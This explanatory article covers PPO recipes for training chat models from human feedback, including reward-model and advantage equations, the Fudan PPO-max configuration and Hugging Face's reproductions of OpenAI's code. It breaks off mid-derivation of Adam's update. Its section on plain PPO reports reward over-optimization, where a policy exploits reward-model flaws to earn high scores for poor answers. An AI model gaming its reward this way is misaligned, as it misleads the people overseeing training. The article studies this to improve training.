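# PPO recipes for training chat models from human feedback, 2023 to 2024

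## How does PPO train a chat model, and what does it leave undecided?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a system's behaviour by trial and error against a numerical reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the standard optimizer in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and PPO trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly.

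Three OpenAI papers extended the method to language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts, a task known as TL;DR. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a wide range of instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training.

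Open research groups then tried to match these results and often failed. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, a report from Fudan University, describe a cycle of failed runs and expensive trial and error. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, attribute these failures to subtle implementation details, slow training, and the difficulty of judging answers to open-ended instructions. The equations were already public, but copying them correctly still leaves room for error.

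### From example answers to a reward model

Training has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example answers and the developers train a pretrained model to imitate them, which produces the SFT model. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage.

The second stage produces the reward model. Labelers see several answers to the same prompt and rank them. The developers take a copy of the SFT model, remove the layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer with a single output, the score. They then minimize this loss:

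$$L_{\text{RM}}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(S_\psi(x,y_w) - S_\psi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, and $y_l$ is the other answer. $S_\psi$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\psi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the comparisons. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%.

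The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores until the human-written demonstrations averaged 0. The reward model is also a fairly noisy predictor of human preferences. When the researchers split their labelers into five groups and trained on four of them, the reward models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's preferences. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, though, which limits how accurate a reward model can be.

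PPO is the third stage, and it needs prompts but no new human labels. The policy, the language model in training, starts from the SFT model. It writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than predicted and lowers that of the rest. The updated policy then writes a new batch of answers. The InstructGPT runs used 256,000 answers to about 31,000 distinct prompts, or around eight per prompt.

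### Four models and one reward

During this stage, the hardware has to hold up to four models. The policy generates the answers. The reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, supplies the probabilities for measuring how far the policy has drifted. The reward model, also frozen, scores finished answers. The value model, trained alongside the policy, predicts at each token the reward still to come. Even at OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and value model for policies of every size, because 175-billion-parameter versions needed far more computation and reward-model training was unstable at that size.

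The score covers a whole answer, while PPO works token by token. Write the answer as tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta\big[\ell_t(\pi_{\text{old}}) - \ell_t(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \begin{cases} S_\psi(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy at the time it wrote the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. For any model $\pi$, $\ell_t(\pi) = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the log-probability it gives to token $t$, where $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before $t$. The bracket is the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to the same token, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The summed differences, averaged over the policy's own answers, equal the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two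 probability distributions are. The KL penalty is named after it. The average is never negative, but the term for a single token can be, in which case the penalty becomes a small bonus.

The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy will find odd answers that score highly but that no person would like, a problem called over-optimization.

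### From rewards to advantages

Almost all of the reward arrives at the last token, yet the first token may have decided the quality of the answer. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) spreads the credit backwards with the help of the value model. Let $V_t$ be the value model's prediction just before token $t$, with $V_{T+1} = 0$ because nothing follows the last token. Then

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

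with $\hat{A}_{T+1} = 0$. The quantity $\delta_t$ is the surprise at one step: the reward received plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage, a sum of this surprise and all later ones, in which each further step counts for less. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks rewards that lie further in the future, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the estimate leans on the value model.

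In this example, a three-token answer has a score of 2.0, with $\beta = 0.05$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The log-probability differences from the reference model are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and the value model predicts 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5.

| Token | Log-probability difference | Reward $r_t$ | Prediction $V_t$ | Surprise $\delta_t$ | Advantage $\hat{A}_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.025 | 1.0 | 0.175 | 0.906 |
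| 2 | 0.2 | −0.010 | 1.2 | 0.290 | 0.770 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 2.005 | 1.5 | 0.505 | 0.505 |

The third token's reward is the score of 2.0 plus a bonus of 0.005, which is added because the policy gave that token a lower probability than the reference model did. PPO computes the advantages from the last token to the first. The third token's advantage is 0.505, the second's is 0.290 + 0.95 × 0.505 = 0.770, and the first's is 0.175 + 0.95 × 0.770, or about 0.91. The first two tokens have positive advantages despite their slightly negative rewards because the answer as a whole did better than predicted.

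With $\lambda = 0$ the advantages would be the surprises (0.175, 0.290 and 0.505), and the final score would affect the first token's advantage only through the value model's next prediction. With $\lambda = 1$ they would be 0.970, 0.795 and 0.505, the rewards collected from each token onwards minus the prediction at that token. Lower values of $\lambda$ make the advantages more sensitive to the value model's errors, while higher values add more of the noise that comes from sampling whole answers.

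### The clipped update

PPO now changes the policy to favour tokens with positive advantages, within limits. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The algorithm maximizes

$$L_{\text{policy}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right]$$

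where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and clip forces the ratio into the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the first token of the example had probability 0.20 when the policy generated it, and updates on this batch have since raised it to 0.26. The ratio is 1.3, so the unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.906 = 1.178 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.906 = 1.087. The minimum is the clipped term, which stays constant once the token's probability exceeds 0.24, so the token no longer contributes to the update. Had the advantage been −0.906, the minimum would have been the unclipped term, −1.178, and the update would still push the probability back down. Clipping therefore removes a token's contribution only when its probability has moved past the clipping limit in the direction the advantage favors.

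Schulman and colleagues had good evidence for clipping on simulated robot tasks. Across seven tasks, with scores rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while training with no limit averaged −0.39. They also tried a penalty on the KL divergence between successive policies, which reached 0.74 at best. That penalty measures the change since the last batch, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF measures the whole distance from the reference model. Ratio clipping does not limit that whole distance, since a token whose probability rises by the permitted 20% in each of ten successive batches ends up about six times as likely as it was.

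The value model learns by ordinary regression:

$$L_{\text{value}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(V_{\phi,t} - G_t\big)^2\right]$$

$\phi$ stands for the value model's parameters, $V_{\phi,t}$ for its current prediction and $G_t$ for the target. The target has more than one definition. Zheng and colleagues define it as the sum of the rewards from token $t$ onwards, which gives 1.970, 1.995 and 2.005 in the example. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), a Google study of PPO and related algorithms, also describes fitting the GAE estimate, which is the advantage plus the old prediction and gives 1.906, 1.970 and 2.005. The difference is small here but grows with longer answers and worse predictions.

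### Choices the equations do not settle

A programmer who has implemented all of this still has many choices to make, starting with how to scale the rewards and advantages. The reward combines a score in arbitrary units with a penalty in units of log-probability, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the score. In the example, the score is 2.0 and the three penalties sum to 0.03. Another reward model might rank answers identically but give scores ten times as large, and the same $\beta$ would then restrain the policy a tenth as much. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which compares PPO with a simpler method, notes that reward models trained under different settings can have very different output ranges, although its PPO runs coped well with the variation. Developers can rescale or clip the scores before using them in PPO. They can do the same to the advantages, and if they also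 subtract the batch average, a token's small positive advantage can become negative.

PPO also leaves open the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$. Ouyang and colleagues set it to 0.02, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used 0.05 for most runs. $\beta$ doesn't have to be constant, either. The 2019 OpenAI team found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds ended at quite different distances from the starting model, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to steer towards a chosen distance.

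PPO also leaves open how to initialize the value model. Ouyang and colleagues initialized it from the reward model, but the equations also allow a copy of the SFT model or a model with an untrained output layer. A poor initialization distorts the first updates. If the value model in the example predicted 0 everywhere, the advantages would be about 1.775, 1.895 and 2.005, much larger than before, and the last token would get the most credit instead of the first.

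The effect of clipping depends on batch size and the number of passes over each batch. In the first update after sampling, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected 512 answers, split them into eight minibatches of 64 and went through them once, so a ratio could move away from 1 only through the updates on earlier minibatches. Schulman and colleagues had made between 3 and 15 passes over each batch, depending on the task. Both used a clipping range of 0.2 in their main settings, but clipping has much more effect with ten passes than with one.

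Finally, some answers reach the length limit and break off without an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. The equations need only a last token, and the reward model will score the answer there even if it stops mid-sentence. Developers may accept that score, replace it with a low fixed one, or drop the answer, and the policy learns something different about when to stop in each case.

### Earlier evidence from simulated robots

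Researchers knew well before 2023 that choices of this sort could make or break PPO. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, went through OpenAI's public PPO code and found nine features that its paper either omitted or barely described. They included dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, lowering the learning rate over time, a particular scheme for the initial weights, and limits on the size of gradients. Another was value clipping, which replaces the plain squared error with

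$$\max\left[(V_{\phi,t} - G_t)^2,\; \big(\text{clip}(V_{\phi,t},\, V_{\text{old},t} - \epsilon,\, V_{\text{old},t} + \epsilon) - G_t\big)^2\right]$$

where $V_{\text{old},t}$ is the earlier prediction. The formula gives the value model no credit for moving far from that prediction in one go.

Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated walkers with all 16 combinations of four of these features. Reward scaling, the learning-rate schedule and the initial weights each made a significant difference. To test whether PPO's advantage over its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), came from the algorithm or from the extras, they ran each algorithm with and without the extras. Each figure is based on at least 80 trained agents.

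| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The extras mattered more than the choice of algorithm on every task, and on Humanoid the older algorithm with the extras beat PPO. A version of PPO with well-tuned extras but no ratio clipping scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831 on the three tasks, beating the bare clipped version on each. This is strong evidence that a published description of PPO, even with exact equations, does not determine how well it will perform.

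Andrychowicz and colleagues ran a much wider study, building more than 50 choices into one program and training over 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks. They varied related choices together because the best value of one often depends on another. Making several passes over each batch was crucial for learning from limited data. Value clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried. Rescaling the value model's targets was crucial on two tasks but did significant harm on a third, so settings may not transfer even from one simulated robot to another. The most surprising result came from making the initial weights of the policy's last layer smaller, so that the first actions hardly depended on what the robot observed. This raised performance on Humanoid by 66%.

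That last finding shows why these studies are hard to apply to chat models. An SFT model already writes fluent answers, so nobody wants to start by making its output independent of the prompt. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units from scratch, which had no earlier competence to lose. Several of their extras, such as rescaling the robot's sensor readings, have no obvious counterpart when the input is text.

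The robot experiments had no reference model, which matters at least as much. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a KL penalty towards a fixed distribution, but this was a standard normal distribution over actions, which held no knowledge worth keeping. The penalty brought little benefit, and they suspected that PPO's own limits on each update made it redundant. In RLHF the penalty serves a different purpose, because the reward comes from a learned and fallible model. A simulated robot that collects more reward is by definition better at its task, whereas a chat model with a higher score may only be exploiting a weakness in the reward model. The robot experiments also had no equivalent of a half-finished answer. The way the program handled episodes cut off by the time limit made no difference, and the researchers thought this was probably because the limit of 1,000 steps was so high.

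Zheng and colleagues cited both studies and retested the tricks on language models in the experiments that led to their PPO-max configuration. Huang and colleagues instead rebuilt OpenAI's summarization pipeline from scratch and recorded more than 20 implementation details.

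## What did the Fudan group test, and what went into PPO-max?

In a July 2023 report, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance tried the earlier tricks on a 7-billion-parameter chat model and combined the ones that helped into PPO-max. PPO-max keeps the four models and the basic training loop of PPO. It mostly changes how the scores are scaled, how the value model is prepared and how the policy's movement is limited. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a new variant of PPO, which makes it sound more novel than it is.

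### Two imperfect reward models

The researchers trained one reward model for English and one for Chinese. The English one started from LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, and was trained on 160,000 answer pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. The Chinese one started from OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of LLaMA further pretrained on Chinese text. Professional annotators labeled 39,000 pairs of Chinese answers, and the researchers used 30,000 of them for training.

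Zheng and colleagues added a term to the usual loss on pairs of answers to train the model to reproduce the preferred answer. Their printed formula gives this term the wrong sign, probably because of a typing error. They write that the model should imitate the preferred answer, but code that copies the formula and minimizes the term would make that answer less likely.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to whether a reward model was ready for PPO. Both reward models were about as accurate after 200 of the 1,000 training steps as after a full pass over the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results when the researchers used the 200-step version.

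The group also examined the test pairs on which the reward models and annotators disagreed most. The Chinese reward model gave higher scores to longer answers that contained invented facts. One prompt asked who the gymnast Zou Kai is, and the model scored an answer with the wrong birth year and birthplace well above a shorter, correct one. The English reward model gave low scores to answers that admitted lacking information. For a request for an Iraqi recipe, it scored a confident but inaccurate reply above one that asked for more details. PPO can pass such flaws on to the policy.

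### The setup for PPO

Most of the PPO experiments used Chinese data. The researchers first fine-tuned OpenChineseLLaMA for two passes over a million instruction examples, 600,000 of which were multi-turn conversations. The policy and the reference model both started from the resulting SFT model. For PPO, they wrote two sets of prompts, one to train the model to be helpful and the other to train it to avoid harmful answers.

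| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Model size | 7 billion parameters |
| Prompts | 20,000 for helpfulness, 8,000 for harmlessness |
| Answers sampled per batch | 128 |
| Answers per update | 32 |
| Policy learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Value model learning rate | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning-rate warmup | First 10% of steps |
| GAE parameter λ | 0.9 |

Each batch of 128 answers yields four updates per pass, compared with eight in the InstructGPT runs. The policy's learning rate is about a third of the value model's and a nineteenth of the peak SFT rate. In describing their setup, the researchers don't say how many passes they made over each batch, which partly determines how often ratio clipping takes effect.

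To save time, Zheng and colleagues ran most comparisons on a random subset of the Chinese data and stopped each run once they could judge the method. These comparisons are therefore better evidence of whether a setting keeps training stable than of how good a fully trained model would be.

### How plain PPO collapses

The researchers began with a plain version of PPO. Reward scores rose and losses settled, as they would in a successful run, but higher scores did not mean better answers when people and GPT-4 judged them. The policy had drifted into patterns of writing that the reward model scored unusually highly, and it produced them regardless of the prompt. Zheng and colleagues call this form of over-optimization pattern collapse.

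The losses probably gave no warning because both depend on the reward model's scores, so an answer that exploits the reward model counts as a success. If the policy keeps repeating one pattern, the reward may even become easier for the value model to predict.

The distribution of scores was more informative than the average. On a sample of validation prompts, the distribution kept its shape while training was stable and developed a long tail of extreme scores after the collapse. The researchers argue that the highest possible score varies by prompt, so the best policy should appear before the collapse.

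They then compared good and bad policies to find measurements that would reveal the problem during training. They settled on the KL divergence from the reference model, the average length of the answers, and perplexity, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its own text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

If the policy gives every token in an answer a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If it gives every token a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. In the collapsed runs, perplexity fell because the policy had become very confident in a few patterns. The answers also became uniformly longer. A rising KL divergence is a sign that the policy may be moving toward text on which the reward model is unreliable.

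A developer can compute all three without the reward model, so they remain useful when its scores are misleading. They are also much cheaper than having people or GPT-4 judge answers throughout a run.

These measurements can reveal a serious failure, but Zheng and colleagues found it hard to tell two models of similar ability apart during training. Length and perplexity also changed similarly early in training under every method they tried, including the stable ones. They suspect a bias in the reward model, which would fit the Chinese model's high scores for long answers. A sharp change in several measurements at once is therefore more worrying than a gradual increase in length, which is weak evidence of collapse.

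Earlier work at Anthropic had found that scores rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. That relationship appeared weak in the Fudan experiments, which used smaller models, so the researchers could not rely on a simple formula connecting the two.

### The PPO-max configuration

PPO-max starts by normalizing the scores. The program keeps a record of past scores, subtracts their mean $\mu$ from each new score, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and clips the result:

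$$\tilde{S} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{S_\psi(x,y) - \mu}{s},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

Suppose past scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After normalization, a new score of 2.0 stays at 2.0, while a score of 6.0 becomes 10. With an illustrative limit of $\delta = 5$, clipping reduces the 10 to 5, so one unusually high score cannot dominate the update. Normalization also keeps the arbitrary scale of the raw scores from mattering, because the mean and standard deviation grow or shrink with them.

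The program then subtracts the KL penalty at each token. Because this step comes after the clipping, $\delta$ limits the score but not the penalty. Zheng and colleagues consider the penalty critical for long runs and used a coefficient of 0.05 when testing it.

The value model starts as a copy of the reward model, although the researchers note that scoring a finished answer is a different task from predicting the reward at every token. To address this, they train the value model alone before PPO begins, so that its first advantage estimates are less erratic. They recommend this instead of a learning-rate warmup.

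Their instructions for this step are hard to follow. They say to optimize "only the reward model" until the value loss approaches zero, but presumably mean the value model, since the reward model stays fixed. A loss of exactly zero is also unrealistic on newly sampled answers, because the first half of an answer does not determine how the policy will finish it. In March 2024, a user asked on the issue page of the code's OpenLMLab repository how to do this training in practice.

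PPO-max also clips the value loss, which Andrychowicz and colleagues had found harmful on robots. Combining this with normalized and clipped scores seems to conflict with the Fudan researchers' own advice against mixing modifications to the scores, advantages and value loss.

Gradient clipping is a more general precaution. The gradient $g$ is the list of changes that an update would make to the model's parameters, before the learning rate scales them. If its overall size $\lVert g \rVert$ exceeds a limit $c$, the program shrinks the whole list:

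$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Gradient clipping with a limit of 1 shrinks a gradient of size 4 to a quarter of its size but keeps its direction. It differs from ratio clipping, which works on individual tokens. Developers usually enable gradient clipping to reduce the effect of noisy data. Zheng and colleagues saw little difference between runs when they varied the limit, but they left clipping on by default. That seems reasonable for a safeguard that takes little compute, although their test gives no reason to expect that tuning the limit would fix a failing run.

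PPO-max also uses a small experience buffer, which holds the sampled answers the policy trains on. With a large buffer, the policy may have changed considerably by the time it reaches the last answers, whose advantages were calculated for an older version of it. A small buffer makes the program sample new answers more often, which takes more computation.

Finally, PPO-max adds a pretraining loss, which InstructGPT had also used. While the policy learns from its scored answers, it continues to predict ordinary text from a pretraining dataset $D$. The algorithm maximizes

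$$L_{\text{policy}}(\theta) + c_{\text{pt}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

where $z$ is a passage of that text and $c_{\text{pt}}$ sets the weight of the extra term. The purpose is to reduce the "alignment tax", the loss of language skills and knowledge that can accompany training on human preferences.

### What the researchers left out

PPO-max left out several other tricks. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, without subtracting the mean, made little difference to training, although Engstrom and colleagues had found it valuable on robots. Normalizing and clipping advantages had effects similar to normalizing and clipping scores, so the researchers chose to adjust the scores.

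The Fudan group also rejected an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its choice of tokens. The bonus could stabilize training, but changing its clipping threshold by only 10% made runs fail. They also tried computing the probability ratios against the reference model instead of the recent policy. Combined with the KL penalty, this made training steadier, but the final policy performed worse. Changing the clipping range for the ratios had little effect and did not stabilize training as a KL penalty did.

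These verdicts rest largely on training curves, and the researchers had shown that a model can give bad answers even when its curve looks healthy. Their three monitoring measurements make the curves more informative, but a method that looks stable in a short run on a subset of the data may still fail later. Some of the methods they tested showed signs of the same collapse as training went on.

### The released code

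Zheng and colleagues describe PPO-max without giving values for the clipping limits, the size of the buffer or the weight of the pretraining loss, and refer readers to their code for the details. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Why High RM Scores Don't Guarantee Better LLMs* reproduces some lines from the training program, which show separate switches for normalizing scores and advantages and for clipping the scores, the advantages, the value loss and the policy loss. The program also has an optional entropy term. Running the code therefore reproduces PPO-max only if the right switches are on.

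*MOSS RLHF* (2023), the project's public code page, offers the English SFT model, reward model and final policy, along with the Chinese reward model. The group withheld the Chinese SFT model, citing unspecified limitations. They ran most of their comparisons in Chinese, so outside researchers who wanted to repeat those experiments had to supply their own starting model.

According to the same page, the work won the best paper award at a 2023 NeurIPS workshop on instruction tuning. *Delve into PPO*, another version of the report, has the same central conclusion that policy constraints are the key to making PPO work.

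### Starting PPO without SFT

Zheng and colleagues also tried skipping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by starting the policy from a pretrained model and keeping the rest of PPO-max. The policy's ability to produce language deteriorated severely, and its answers scored lower than those of a policy that had gone through SFT.

A likely explanation is that PPO can only learn from answers the policy already produces. A pretrained model may continue a question with more questions or unrelated text. If almost none of its samples are good answers, the scores contain little information about how to improve. The reward model is also scoring text quite different from the answers in its training data, so its ranking of these samples may be unreliable.

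The experiment supports doing SFT before PPO with this 7-billion-parameter model and this kind of reward model. It does not show how much SFT is necessary, or whether a stronger pretrained model could do without it. *MOSS RLHF* nevertheless suggests that users without the Chinese SFT model could use their own or "a strong base model". Given the group's result, using their own SFT model looks much safer.

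### Did PPO-max produce better answers?

With the full configuration, Zheng and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps without the collapse they had seen in plain PPO. They then tested the English and Chinese policies on held-out prompts. For each prompt, annotators chose between one answer from the PPO-max policy and one from the SFT model it had started from.

PPO-max's largest gain over the SFT model was in harmlessness. On English harmlessness prompts, annotators preferred the PPO-max policy 62% of the time and the SFT model 5%. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. If the remaining judgments were ties, PPO-max won about 93% of the decided comparisons on harmlessness and 59% on helpfulness. The Chinese policy also improved in both categories. GPT-4's judgments were broadly similar, with more ties on harmlessness and a larger advantage for PPO-max on helpfulness.

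In the sample answers, when asked for a scam aimed at old people, the English SFT model proposed a fake charity followed by letters about a lottery prize, while the PPO-max policy refused. Both models gave reasonable answers to a harmless question about the origin of life, but the PPO-max answer was longer and listed several theories. Some of the gain in helpfulness may therefore reflect a preference for longer, more detailed answers, though the overall percentages do not separate length from quality.

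The group also compared its models with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613), using GPT-4 as the judge and only harmlessness prompts. The English model lost 45% of the comparisons after SFT and 24% after PPO-max, while the Chinese model's losses fell from 37% to 29%. The researchers claim "comparable alignment performance with ChatGPT" in their introduction, but acknowledge in the evaluation that their models still lag behind.

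These results are good evidence that PPO-max improved on SFT, but weaker evidence that it improved on other versions of PPO, because the annotators did not compare the finished PPO-max policies with plain PPO policies. They also did not judge versions of PPO-max with one component removed at a time, so the percentages don't show how much of the gain came from individual components such as the pretrained value model or the clipped scores.

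PPO also lowered the Chinese model's scores on C-Eval, a test with about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Adding the pretraining loss made the drop smaller.

Zheng and colleagues include the pretraining loss in their written description of PPO-max, but in the C-Eval comparison they treat PPO-max and the version with that loss as separate models. It is therefore unclear whether the policies that the annotators judged were trained with the pretraining loss. Anyone trying to reproduce the preference results would have to settle this first.

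The researchers acknowledge other limits. They worked mainly with one model size and did not study how the results change with larger models or more data. They considered their preference data too limited to evaluate the reward models fully, and they relied on human and GPT-4 judgments instead of a broad set of benchmarks. They focused on keeping PPO stable rather than on getting the best final performance, and they warn that stability does not guarantee better answers. Even with their monitoring measurements, they could not reliably predict during training how good the finished model would be.

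## Which details were needed to reproduce OpenAI's results?

Zheng and colleagues changed PPO until it stopped collapsing. Shengyi Huang of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains software for training them, instead worked with two groups of co-authors to copy OpenAI's programs as closely as they could and write down the details that mattered. In the blog post *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and von Werra (2023) rebuilt the code behind OpenAI's 2019 paper. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues then reproduced OpenAI's 2020 results on TL;DR summarization in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

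If a reproduction uses a whole set of details at once and its results match the original, the set is sufficient, at least for that task and those models, but any one of the details may still be unnecessary. To measure the effect of a single detail, researchers run an ablation, in which they change that detail and keep everything else fixed, as Engstrom and colleagues did with their simulated walkers.

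Huang, Liu and von Werra noticed that OpenAI's code gives each of its eight graphics processors (GPUs) a different random seed for sampling answers but uses the same seed on all of them to shuffle the dataset, which they believe is a bug. A reproduction that copied this bug could match OpenAI's learning curves perfectly, but that would not show that the bug helps.

### Rebuilding the 2019 code

In the two stylistic tasks in the 2019 experiments, the policy read 64 tokens of text and wrote the next 24, and the reward model scored the continuation for either positive sentiment or vivid description. The descriptiveness task had only about 5,000 human labels, so OpenAI trained the reward model for a single pass over the data, gradually lowering the learning rate to zero.

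Huang, Liu and von Werra first had to get OpenAI's program running again so that they had results to match. It used an early version of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, and would run on only one type of rented machine, with eight GPUs of 32 gigabytes each. Part of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, so they substituted similar public datasets. Their own version, written in the newer library PyTorch, produced learning curves almost identical to those of the original program on both tasks. This comparison was with a fresh run of OpenAI's code, not with the curves in the 2019 paper. An edition of the post for the ICLR 2024 blog track also covers a version in JAX, another machine learning library.

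They did not reproduce the 2019 paper's summarization results. OpenAI had described its summarizers as "smart copiers" that mostly lifted sentences from the source text. Huang, Liu and von Werra saw the reward rise, but their policy overfitted and did not learn to copy in this way. They did not pursue it because a single run took almost four days on a machine that cost $31.21 an hour, or nearly $3,000 in total. Their catalogue is therefore good evidence about short stylistic continuations but little evidence about longer tasks.

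One detail was how answers ended. The 2019 policy always wrote 24 tokens, even if it produced an EOS token earlier. OpenAI's program looked for a period between tokens 16 and 24 and cut the answer off there. If it found none, it replaced the reward model's score with −1. The OpenAI researchers used the period, which they described as a crude approximation to the end of a sentence, mainly to make the labelers' job easier.

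The severity of a −1 score depends on the scale of the other scores. In 2019 OpenAI normalized the scores much as PPO-max does, except that it took the mean and standard deviation from samples written by the pretrained model. The average sample gets 0, so a score of −1 places an answer without a period one standard deviation below the average sample. OpenAI's code makes this adjustment both before and after training the reward model.

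### Keeping the probabilities consistent

PPO compares each token's probability under the policy that generated it, the policy after later updates, and the reference model. A programmer can easily compute one of these probabilities in a different way from the others.

Sampling temperature is one source of error. A language model gives every candidate token a number called a logit, and the program converts the logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. For example, if there are only two candidates, with logits of 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 73% without the division and 81% at a temperature of 0.7. If the policy samples at 0.7 but the program later computes log-probabilities without the division, the ratios and KL penalties are calculated for a different policy from the one that generated the answers. In an informal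 test without the division, Huang, Liu and von Werra found that the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

Dropout causes a similar problem. It switches off a random part of a network at each training step to reduce overfitting, so the same model gives the same token a different probability each time. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.20 while writing an answer and 0.25 when the program recomputes it. The ratio is then 1.25 before the first update. With a clipping limit of 1.2 and a positive advantage, the token contributes nothing to that update. The same noise also affects the KL penalty.

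OpenAI switched dropout off for policy training in 2019, and both reproductions do the same. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues also switch it off for SFT and the reward model, for consistency. Neither group ran PPO with dropout on to measure the harm. This is not a serious gap, because the argument against dropout follows directly from the definition of PPO's probability ratio, but an experiment would show how much dropout can be used before training suffers.

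The sign of the KL penalty also matters, and a worked example by Huang, Liu and von Werra gets it wrong. They subtract the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, multiply the difference by β and add the result to the reward, when it should be subtracted. Copying the example literally would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.

### Why the same Adam settings gave different updates

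OpenAI trained its models with Adam, an optimizer, which turns gradients into changes to the model's parameters. TensorFlow and PyTorch both provide Adam, but in their 2023 catalogue, Huang, Liu and von Werra found that the two versions behave differently with identical settings.

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradient $g_t$ and another, $v_t$, of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

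The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are unrelated to the KL coefficient. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the first steps of training, and Adam corrects them:

$$\hat{m}_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat{v}_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

PyTorch then subtracts the following amount from the parameter, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero (not the clipping range):

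$$\Delta_t^{\text{PyTorch}} = \alpha\,\frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}+\varepsilon}$$

TensorFlow applies the corrections to the learning rate instead, and adds $\varepsilon$ to the uncorrected average:

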